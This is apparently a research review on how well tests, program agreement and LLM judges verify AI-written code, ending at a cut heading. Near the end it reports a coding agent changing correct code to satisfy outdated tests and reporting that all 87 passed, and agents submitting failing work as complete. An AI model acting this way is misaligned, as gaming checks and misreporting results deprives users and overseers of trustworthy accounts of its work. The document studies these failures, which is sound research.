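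The procedure accounts for part of the imbalance. A test that passes on the faulty code is either weak or fault-enforcing. All the fault-revealing tests still failed after the last revision, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. A suite produced in this way passes whether or not the code is correct, so the pass is not evidence of correctness. The suite can also do harm later, because a fault-enforcing test fails when somebody fixes the bug. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, and 83–91% still enforced their fault at the end. The faults were artificial and the study used only one model, so the rates may differ for real bugs and stronger models.

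Models sometimes write tests that do not match the code they are given. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) asked eight models to write passing tests for altered versions of existing programs, without a description of the task. Of the 119,163 tests written for versions whose behaviour had changed, 23,977 failed on the altered code. More than 99% of these passed on the original program, which the models had not seen in that session. For example, one program counted distinct strings, and its altered version skipped the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that expected 10 for ten different strings, but the altered program returned 9.

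Haroon and colleagues count this as a failure because they had asked for tests of the altered code. But if the change had been an accidental bug, the test would have caught it. The models could probably recall or guess what the code normally does because the programs came from a public collection and solve standard problems. A model has no such knowledge of a new feature in a private project, and it can't correct a misreading it made when writing the program.

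### Blind spots in the inputs

Generated tests also omit some kinds of input much more often than others. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 generated test files, each for one Java function. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the files for 895 complex functions using four prompting methods. The models had access to the functions' code, which the study treated as correct.

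Of the 14,320 test files, 10,329 (72.1%) were usable. Another 623 failed because an expected output did not match the function's actual output. These made up 15.6% of the unusable files and 4.4% of all files. Most of the other unusable files did not compile, crashed or contained a placeholder instead of tests. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, produced more than half of the unusable files.

For the usable files, Shi and colleagues listed the special values that each function's parameters could take and checked whether any test supplied them. Tests covered both values of true-or-false parameters more than 93% of the time on average. They covered empty strings and collections in 38.8% of the cases where these applied, null (a missing value) in 34.8%, and negative numbers in 23.8%.

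The researchers then disabled parts of each function to see whether a test would fail. When they emptied a catch block, which handles an error, the tests scored 0.10, where 1 means they detected every such change. The score was 0.31 for the default branch of a switch statement, which handles values that no other branch covers. The same gaps appeared in simpler functions. A program that mishandles empty lists or hides errors could therefore pass many generated suites, even if all their expected outputs are correct.

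The percentages overstate the importance of some gaps, because Shi and colleagues worked out the special values mostly from parameter types and so expected a null test even where callers never pass null. Their program also couldn't trace every argument to its value, so it may have missed some tests that did cover a special case. But like code coverage, the method can't detect missing features, because all its requirements come from the code.

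### Ways to get better expected outputs

The simplest remedy is to write the tests from the task description alone, in a conversation that does not contain the program. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, this raised fault detection from about 14% to 25%. The method depends on the description containing enough information and the model reading it correctly, though a somewhat vague description may be good enough. On short Python problems with deliberately weakened descriptions, tests written from the description alone had a detection rate 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points higher than tests written from the original description and the code together. Even in a new conversation, however, the model may repeat a misreading of the task that is already in the program.

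Other methods check the tests against several programs. ConVerTest, by Taherkhani and colleagues, first has a model write the scenario for each test without an expected output. The model then completes each scenario several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common version. Separately, the model writes several programs and revises them after answering questions about possible mistakes. ConVerTest groups the programs as CodeT does, but scores each group by multiplying the square root of the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. It then uses a program from the highest-scoring group as the reference and discards every test that this program fails.

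The square root gives less weight to large groups. In the example above, group A would score 5 × √4 = 10 and group B would score 8 × √2 ≈ 11.3, so ConVerTest would choose group B, whereas CodeT chose group A. Neither rule is better in general, because the square root helps when many programs share a mistake but hurts when wrong tests happen to favour a small group.

On BigCodeBench and another set of Python problems, ConVerTest raised the share of valid tests by up to 39% over the baselines. Voting on the completions alone raised it by 7–19%. The final filter relies on the chosen program being correct. If that program is wrong, the filter removes the tests that would expose its fault and keeps those that require it.

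DUET, a method from Han and colleagues, predicts each test's expected output in two ways. In the first, the model writes a program and DUET runs it on the input. In the second, the model writes pseudocode, an informal outline of the steps, and works through it in words. A small coding error can make the program fail, and the model may make errors when it traces many steps in words. DUET repeats both methods several times and takes a vote, giving extra weight to a method whose answers all agree.

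On the LiveCodeBench output questions, taking a vote among several direct answers from GPT-4 Turbo gave 74.2% accuracy. Voting among the outputs of generated programs gave 75.5%, and DUET gave 81.1%. On a smaller set of questions, correct generated code always produced the right output, but incorrect code did so only 39.4% of the time.

Predictions that are better on average do not always make better tests for choosing a program. Han and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 20 programs for each of 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems, then used five generated tests to choose among each problem's programs.

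| Source of the expected outputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No tests, random choice | 33.9% |
| The model's direct answers (CodeT) | 54.2% |
| Running generated programs | 48.6% |
| Working through pseudocode | 55.9% |
| Both routes (DUET) | 57.4% |

Running generated programs did worse here than direct answers, although it had predicted outputs slightly better in the other experiment. Han and colleagues suggest this is because the expected outputs depend on the same kind of code that the tests have to judge. If most of the programs are wrong, the expected outputs are probably wrong too, and if most are right, there is little need for a test. Pseudocode avoids errors in the code itself, but both of DUET's routes start from the same model's reading of the description, so DUET cannot correct a misreading that affects both.

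### Do agents benefit from their own tests?

Coding agents often write tests while they work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied whether this helps them pass the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. They analysed 3,000 runs by six models. GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The test files contained more statements that printed values for the agent to read than statements that checked a result automatically.

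A comparison between models can't isolate the effect of testing, because the models differ in many other ways. Chen, Peng and colleagues therefore reran four of the models on all 500 tasks, telling two to write at least one test file and the other two not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
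| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, which suggests how much results can vary between two runs. Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens without test files.

These results rule out a large benefit from writing tests but not a modest one. Both models that were told to stop writing tests solved fewer tasks, and for Kimi the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. The models could still run the project's existing tests and try out code without saving it in a file, so the experiment did not measure the effect of removing all testing. The models are also from 2025, and newer agents may use their tests differently, since the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached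 97% by September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026).

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a system that writes tests before the program and then revises both after each run. The system had to complete 455 functions in existing Python projects without access to the projects' tests, which determined whether each function was correct. With GPT-5-mini, it solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 61.3% for mini-SWE-agent, the general coding agent that Chen, Peng and colleagues also used. The figures were 90.8% and 84.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 59.3% and 53.0% with Qwen3-Coder-30B.

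The two agents also had different tools and instructions, so tests may not explain the whole difference. In a separate experiment on LiveCodeBench, Yu, Li and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking three models to write tests before the program. The test-first prompt beat the best of the other reasoning prompts by just 0.4 to 1.9 points.

TDD-Agent may also gain from revising its first tests. When a program fails a test, the agent can change either the program or the test, and when the program passes, the agent receives a suggestion to strengthen the tests. DeepSeek rarely stopped when its program first passed, and it improved the most over later rounds. Its tests also improved, with more of its suites passing on the reference solution and catching deliberate changes to it.

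## Agreement among independently generated programs

A generated test needs an expected output, which a model often gets wrong. Comparing several programs for the same task avoids this problem because it needs only inputs. If two programs give different outputs for an input that has one right output, at least one of them is wrong. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that engineers have long used this method, called differential testing, to find bugs in compilers and database systems. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because two programs can make the same mistake.

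### Incoherence and its bound

Valentin and colleagues measure disagreement with a quantity they call incoherence. A model's incoherence on a task, I, is the probability that two programs sampled from the model give different outputs on an input sampled from expected use. If E is the pointwise error, the chance that one sampled program gets such an input wrong, then

$$I \le 2E$$

The proof takes four steps:

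1. Sample two programs, A and B, and one input.
2. If A and B give different outputs, they can't both be right, so A is wrong or B is wrong.
3. The probability of a disagreement is therefore at most the probability that A is wrong plus the probability that B is wrong.
4. Both programs come from the same model, so each of these probabilities is E, and their sum is 2E.

A tester can therefore measure I without an oracle and know that the error is at least I/2. The proof does not assume that A and B make mistakes independently, so the bound holds even when they share mistakes, though shared mistakes can make it very weak.

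Suppose a model writes ten programs, and a tester runs them on one input and compares the outputs of two programs drawn at random with replacement. If seven programs are right and three are wrong in different ways, the outputs agree when both programs are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or when the same wrong program comes up twice (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03). Incoherence is the probability that the outputs disagree, which here is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48.

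| Ten programs on one input | Incoherence | Error is at least | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right, 3 wrong in different ways | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 right, 9 with the same mistake | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 10 with the same mistake | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows look identical to the tester, who sees nine programs agree and one differ. Such cases are more common with yes-or-no outputs, because all the wrong programs must give the same wrong answer. If a share e of the programs is wrong on an input with a yes-or-no output, incoherence is 2e(1 − e), which is the same when e is 10% as when it is 90%.

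### How many errors disagreement detects

To test the measure, Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each HumanEval task and each of 426 MBPP tasks. They produced 1,000 inputs per task by mutating the benchmark's own test inputs, and compared two randomly drawn programs on each. They measured the true error by comparing the programs with the benchmark's reference solution.

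On average, the programs disagreed at least once on 66% of the HumanEval tasks where the model made an error, and on 69% of such MBPP tasks. The paper's abstract describes this as identifying two-thirds of incorrect programs, but these are percentages of tasks, not programs, and a disagreement does not show which program is wrong. The lower bound on error was loose. Average incoherence on MBPP was 0.12, which guarantees an error of at least 0.06, but the measured error was 0.30.

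When all the programs generated for a task agreed, they were wrong less often, but they still gave wrong outputs on 19% of inputs on MBPP and on 5% on HumanEval, about half the overall rate.

Detection rates on HumanEval varied widely between models. The rate was 92% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose mistakes vary from one program to the next, but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which made few errors and usually repeated them. DeepSeek R1 was almost as accurate as Claude 4 Opus but had a detection rate of 75%, so a low error rate does not always mean a low detection rate.

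Detection improves with more programs per task. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, it was 33% with two programs, 70% with ten and 82% with fifty. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 had a much smaller effect. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes the model's samples more varied, increased detection from 56% to 76%. A higher temperature can also change which tasks the model gets wrong, so part of that gain may come from new, scattered mistakes that are easy to detect.

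Disagreement worked better for ranking models. Rankings based on the number of tasks with any disagreement had a correlation of at least 0.92 with pass@1. Average incoherence is less reliable for comparing models because it favours those that repeat their mistakes. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick had the third-lowest average incoherence of the 16 models but the eleventh-lowest average error.

### When two correct programs disagree

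Valentin and colleagues state that their method has no false positives, meaning it never flags a task on which the model makes no errors. This follows from the proof only if every input has exactly one correct output.

Many tasks allow several correct outputs. If several routes between two towns are equally short, for example, two correct programs for finding the shortest route may return different ones. The tester then needs an oracle again, in the form of a checker that recognizes every right answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, dropped six contest problems from their study for this reason.

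The inputs also have to be valid, because correct programs can differ on inputs they never have to handle. Cho and colleagues measured the effect on contest problems by using a tool to judge whether pairs of programs were equivalent, with and without the input limits from the problem statement. Of the pairs they could check, the tool judged 87% correctly with the limits and 72% without them.

Finally, the specification has to settle the answer, or two programs may disagree because they follow different reasonable readings of it.

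The experiment could hardly have revealed false alarms of these kinds, because it counted every difference from the reference solution as an error. When two programs disagree, at least one must differ from the reference. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some task descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference solutions wrong.

### Choosing the majority behaviour

The simplest way to choose among programs whose outputs differ is to run them all on the same inputs, group those with identical outputs and submit one from the largest group. CodeT also groups programs by behaviour, but it uses generated tests with expected outputs.

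Choosing a program from the largest group that behaves the same way can work even when most of the programs are wrong. If 30% of a model's programs for a task are correct and the rest are wrong in many different ways, the correct ones still form the largest group. If 30% are correct and 40% share a mistake, this rule will probably select a program with that mistake, as CodeT can. With a very large pool, the rule solves exactly the tasks where the most common behaviour among the model's programs is correct.

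Programs that behave differently can also end up in the same group because none of the inputs tried separates them. Symbolic equivalence partitioning, developed by Cho and colleagues, searches for inputs that do. It first discards programs that fail the public examples in the problem statement. It then compares each remaining program with one representative of each existing group by symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of actual values and records the conditions that lead to each outcome. A constraint solver looks for a valid input on which the two programs behave differently. The method treats the programs as equivalent if the solver finds no such input within about 15 seconds, and otherwise puts them in different groups. Finally, it selects the representative of the largest group.

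In one LiveCodeBench problem, a program must choose one or more numbers with the largest possible product. All ten model-written programs passed the public examples. The solver found that for the input [0, 0, −1], the first program returned 0 and the second returned 1, which no choice of these numbers can produce. The method sorted the programs into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

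In Cho and colleagues' comparison with CodeT, the method achieved about 60% of the possible gain on both HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, nearly twice CodeT's share. The entire lead came from filtering with the public examples. Without that filter, the success rate fell 4.4 points on HumanEval and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, to just below CodeT's on both. The filter roughly halved the number of cases in which the largest group was mostly wrong.

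Grouping programs by behaviour is much more useful than grouping them by the text of their code. When Cho and colleagues selected programs by code similarity, the success rate rose by only about one point on each benchmark.

With strong models, the accuracy of the majority rule levels off as more programs are generated. With five programs per LiveCodeBench problem, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote at least one correct program for 93.6% of problems, and the majority rule chose a correct one for 87.9%. With twenty programs, the first figure rose to 98.2% but the second only to 88.8%, because for most of the problems that gained a correct program, the correct programs were in the minority.

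### Programs written apart that fail together

Agreement is strong evidence of correctness only if wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways. Tambon and Papadakis identify this as the assumption behind both CodeT and incoherence. Software engineers tested a related assumption long before language models wrote code. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run together, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output they agreed on.

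*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

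Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. Whenever the second program failed, so did the first. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not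 blame the specification for any of the shared faults, since an earlier project had exposed its ambiguities.

Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three that vote. The published failure counts imply that such groups would have failed about once per million inputs if the programs had failed independently. The reply also cites a NASA study of 20 other programs that rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

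*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written in Pascal, Python and Rust by five coding-agent systems and 23 models. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these programs never failed on a million further inputs. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed, 121 consisted of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

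Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, while a much smaller circle, whose diameter joins the two outer points, also contains all three. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

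Some of the recorded failures were less clearly mistakes. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle from the other side, and the specification did not define which angle to use. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when comparisons allow a small tolerance.

Ron and colleagues found that voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, which they present as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. However, one program failed 10,469 times, accounting for over half of all failures. Without it, the remaining programs average about 173 failures each, so voting helped more by outvoting that program than by correcting the mistake that many programs shared.

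### Whether mixing models helps

Programs from different models might share fewer mistakes than programs from one model. Nogueira and colleagues tested this on 224 contest problems with 12 models, five programming languages and three prompt types. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests, then checked whether pairs of faulty programs failed the same further tests more often than expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail two out of ten tests, they would share an average of 0.4 failures by chance.

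On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts, and on edge cases 72% did. The calculation assumes that all tests within each group are equally hard, so part of the overlap may come from hard tests that catch many unrelated mistakes. But the researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found many shared causes. On one problem about connected regions in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, mostly because they used totals such as the size of the grid and ignored the layout. Comparing outputs would flag that problem, since programs that fail on different inputs disagree, but it would not reveal that most of the failures had the same cause.

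The researchers then simulated votes among five programs. When all five came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from at least two models achieved 44%. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly mattered, even to request unconventional solutions.

Mixing models reduced shared failures, but no combination beat the best single model. Groups drawn from the strongest pair, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b, had a reliability of 0.97, while gpt-oss-120b alone had 0.98. A weaker model makes different mistakes, but it also makes more. The study did not include the largest models of its time, so the result may not hold for a group of equally strong models.

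It is unclear whether stronger models share more mistakes or fewer. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. The first study measured overlap in failures, while the second measured agreement on the same wrong answer. Two programs can fail the same test with different outputs, and a program can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a question with three wrong options.

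When models share wrong answers, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. For code, *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) reports that choosing the program most similar to the others consistently failed in groups of different models, a problem it calls the "popularity trap". Favouring dissimilar programs worked better.

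Asking one model for different solutions may produce more variety than sampling from several models. *DivAlgo* (2026) uses a score that roughly counts the distinct algorithms in a set of programs. Pooling ordinary samples from several models raised it from 4.32 to 6.69, while repeatedly asking a single model for different solutions raised it to 8.83. But different algorithms can be based on the same misreading of a task, so a higher score does not guarantee that the programs' mistakes are independent.

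Mixing models also changes what a disagreement proves. If A and B come from different models, the third step of the incoherence proof still holds, but the bound applies to the sum of the two models' error rates:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ disagree}) \le E_A + E_B$$

Suppose a strong model and a weak one disagree on 40% of inputs. If the weak model is wrong on 40% of inputs, its errors could account for every disagreement, so the comparison wouldn't show that the strong model makes any errors.

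## Language models as judges of code

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether code is correct or which of two programs is better. It can assess a single program, whereas methods that compare programs with each other need at least two and do not show which one is wrong. A judge needs no tests, reference solution or special training, unlike learned verifiers, which are trained on programs with known test results.

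### Four forms of judging

| Form | What the judge sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | The specification and one program | Correct or incorrect, or a score |
| Pairwise choice | The specification and two programs | The better program |
| Rubric score | The specification, one program and a list of criteria | Points for each criterion |
| Verdict on behaviour | The specification, an input and the program's output for it | Whether the output fits |

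In the first three forms, the judge reads the code, and some judges can also run it. In the last form, other software runs the program, and the judge may not see the code.

Researchers often test judges on pairs that contain exactly one correct program. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the correct program, and guessing gives 50%. But high pairwise accuracy does not mean that the judge is reliable on single programs. Suppose a judge gives every correct program 9 out of 10 and every wrong one 8, and the user accepts any program that scores at least 7. The judge picks correctly in every pair, yet the user accepts every wrong program. The pairwise task is also easier, because the judge is told that one of the programs is correct and can focus on where they differ.

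The reverse calculation does work. Suppose a judge gives each program in a pair a separate verdict, picks the one it accepts, and tosses a coin if the two verdicts are the same. Its expected pairwise accuracy is then

$$\frac{1 + J}{2}$$

where J is Youden's J, the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the rate for wrong ones. A judge with a J of 0.2 would choose correctly in 60% of pairs.

### Single verdicts and test results

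Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether each of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions was correct. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. Each judge saw a description of the task, the function's signature and the function itself, but not the project it belonged to. A function counted as correct if it passed its tests from CoderEval, a benchmark of programming tasks. The researchers had first removed tasks with unreliable tests, including 26 Java tasks whose tests a function could pass by doing nothing or returning a fixed default value.

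They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If a judge and the tests agree on a share a of the functions, and would agree on a share c by chance given how often each accepts, then

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, with a kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In Java it accepted 72% of the functions that passed the tests and 50% of those that failed, a difference (J) of 0.22. In Python it accepted 46% and 35%, a J of 0.11. It was much stricter in Python, so its error rates in one language would have been a poor guide to those in the other.

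The smaller models could hardly tell correct functions from wrong ones. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, for example, accepted 82% of the passing Java functions and 79% of the failing ones. Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts, two of which asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the choice of prompt made little difference. All eight models are now old, and none is one of the later reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

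### Choosing between two programs

Reasoning models made much better judges in a larger test. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs based on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The judge chooses between two new programs in 2,103 pairs and between two repairs of a faulty program in 2,409. The other 840 pairs each contain two generated tests, one with a wrong expected output. The benchmark's own tests determined which program was correct. The judges could not run anything and saw each pair twice, in opposite orders.

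These are the results for six of the 26 judges:

| Judge | Type | New programs | Repairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasoning | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not reasoning | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Not reasoning, trained to judge | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

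Qwen3-8B outperformed Self-Taught-70B, a model nearly nine times its size that Meta trained specifically to judge. Judge training did not reliably help reasoning models either. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained to judge, averaged 62.6% over the three tasks, while the general model Qwen3-32B averaged 72.4%.

Even the best judges were much less accurate on the pairs labelled hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 62% of the hard pairs of new programs, and many other judges scored below 50%. But Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the top judges judged a pair correctly, so the low scores on hard pairs partly result from that definition.

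The order of the programs changed accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B, for example, tended to choose whichever program came second. Averaging the two orders, as the table does, hides this inconsistency. If a judge chooses correctly in 76% of pairs when the right answer comes first and in 90% when it comes second, its average is 83%, but its choice depends on the order in at least 14% of pairs. A user who asks in both orders can identify these pairs and treat them as undecided.

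Accuracy also depended on which model had written the programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in about 90% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 73% of pairs it had written itself. Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges may respond to style or formatting as well as correctness. But the pairs also cover different problems, and each model's pairs come only from problems on which it produced both a right and a wrong answer. A stronger model's pairs therefore probably come from harder problems.

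In a separate experiment, ten of the judges scored each program in a pair from 1 to 5 without seeing the other. The two programs got the same score about half the time, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that separate scoring is less suitable for code. However, the ties exaggerate the difference between scoring programs separately and comparing them. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7.3%, and the rest were ties. Breaking the ties at random would give it 69% accuracy, compared with 77% when it saw both programs. When its scores did differ, the correct program had the higher one 86% of the time. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the wrong program the higher score more often than the correct one.

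Choosing from a larger set is harder than choosing from two, because a correct program has to beat every wrong one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged sets of five programs it had written, the correct program won all its comparisons in only 42% of cases.

### Cues that have nothing to do with the code

The order of the programs is one of several irrelevant details that can change a verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested twelve kinds of cue by adding them to the judge's prompt without changing the two programs. Some cues suggest that an authority or a majority favours one program, that one program is a refined version of the other, or that a particular model wrote one of them. Others add distracting material or emotional language.

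Several cues made judges more likely to choose the program the cue favoured, so accuracy rose when that program was correct and fell, often sharply, when it was wrong. If half the cues favour the correct program and half the wrong one, these effects can offset each other in the average. A GPT-based judge chose the correct test in 77.5% of pairs without a cue, but in 62.5% with distracting material in the prompt. Some shifts were large enough to change the ranking of the models being compared.

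The open-source judges in the audit were Qwen models, one with only 3 billion parameters, and larger recent models may be less affected by such cues. The cues were more explicit than most that a judge would encounter in practice. But similar ones occur in real projects, where commit messages may include claims that a change is a refined version or that a senior engineer has approved it. A coding agent that writes such a message can influence the judge without improving the code.

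A judge can also fail to return a usable verdict. One general Qwen configuration answered in the required format only about 44% of the time, while the small code-specialized model did so about 99% of the time. Accuracy calculated only from usable verdicts does not account for these failures.

### Twenty requests in a row

Contest problems are short and self-contained, but a coding agent usually changes an existing project, and later changes build on earlier ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studies what happens when nobody checks these changes. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects.

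Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made. A language model wrote the specification from the developers' new tests, with commit messages and issues as background but without access to their code. Models from three families then compared the specification with the tests, and the specification was rewritten until all three accepted it. The researchers kept a chain only if the developers' own changes passed every hidden test at every step.

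An agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and starts from the project as it stood after the previous request. After each submission, the benchmark runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones without showing the agent the results. Cuadron and Gupta define a silent miss as a request that the agent submits as complete but that fails its own tests. They define a regression as a test that passed before the submission and now fails.

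On average, the ten models completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains ended with every hidden test passing. Much of this drop is expected, because if each request independently has a 5% chance of failing, only 36% of chains of 20 will have no failure. The observed share with no failure was just under 40%. The other chains that ended with every test passing had failed at some point but recovered by the last request.

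Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely. In a separate experiment with five models, 4–17% of requests failed after a verified success, depending on the model, compared with 22–30% after a silent miss. The requests that follow a miss may simply be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. The failure rates were then 9 to 19 percentage points lower than after a miss. The smallest of these differences, for Claude Fable 5, could be due to chance.

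### What the agents' own tests were worth

The agents ran tests before 97% of the 55,487 submissions, but passing them barely predicted success on the hidden tests. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Of the failed submissions, 59% followed a passing run. These figures imply that about 61% of successful submissions did too, so a passing run used as a proxy for correctness would have had a Youden's J of only about 0.02.

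Testing may still have helped despite the low figure, because an agent that sees a test fail usually fixes the code before submitting, and the comparison doesn't count mistakes caught this way. But for submitted work, the test result barely predicted whether the code was correct.

The projects' existing tests could also be out of date, because the developers' updated versions were hidden. In one chain, an early request specified an output format without a colon after a name, and Claude Fable 5 implemented it correctly. Two requests later, in a new conversation, it ran the project's old tests, which still expected the colon. It added the colon "so all tests pass" and reported that all 87 passed. The change broke features from two earlier requests.

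Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write test suites from the specification alone. Depending on the model, 30–56% of these suites accepted the developers' correct code. The suites rejected 13–84% of wrong programs, but that range is very uncertain because there were only 7 to 20 projects per model.

### Reviewing finished changes

Another option is to ask a second model to review each change. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 implementations. They took 109 wrong implementations by each model from the chains and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request that the same model had written in another attempt. The reviewer judged each implementation separately, without knowing which model had written it, and could write and run tests. It could accept, reject or abstain.

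The reviewers were right about 53% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 |
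| GPT-6.1 | 42% | 57% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% | 1% | −0.02 |

(Reviews that ended without a decision lower J, which is why GLM-5.3-Flash's is negative.)

The three GPT models were strict and the others lenient, but the stricter models were no better at distinguishing correct implementations from wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong implementations and 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted the correct implementation and rejected its wrong counterpart in only 19% of pairs. Running code did not help much either. The reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, and restricting the analysis to these reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points.

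Models were often more lenient when reviewing their own code, even when they weren't told it was theirs. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but 37–52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so they were more likely to accept their own code whether or not it was correct. This is possibly because a model interprets the specification the same way when it reviews code as when it writes it.

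### Why the sample was hard

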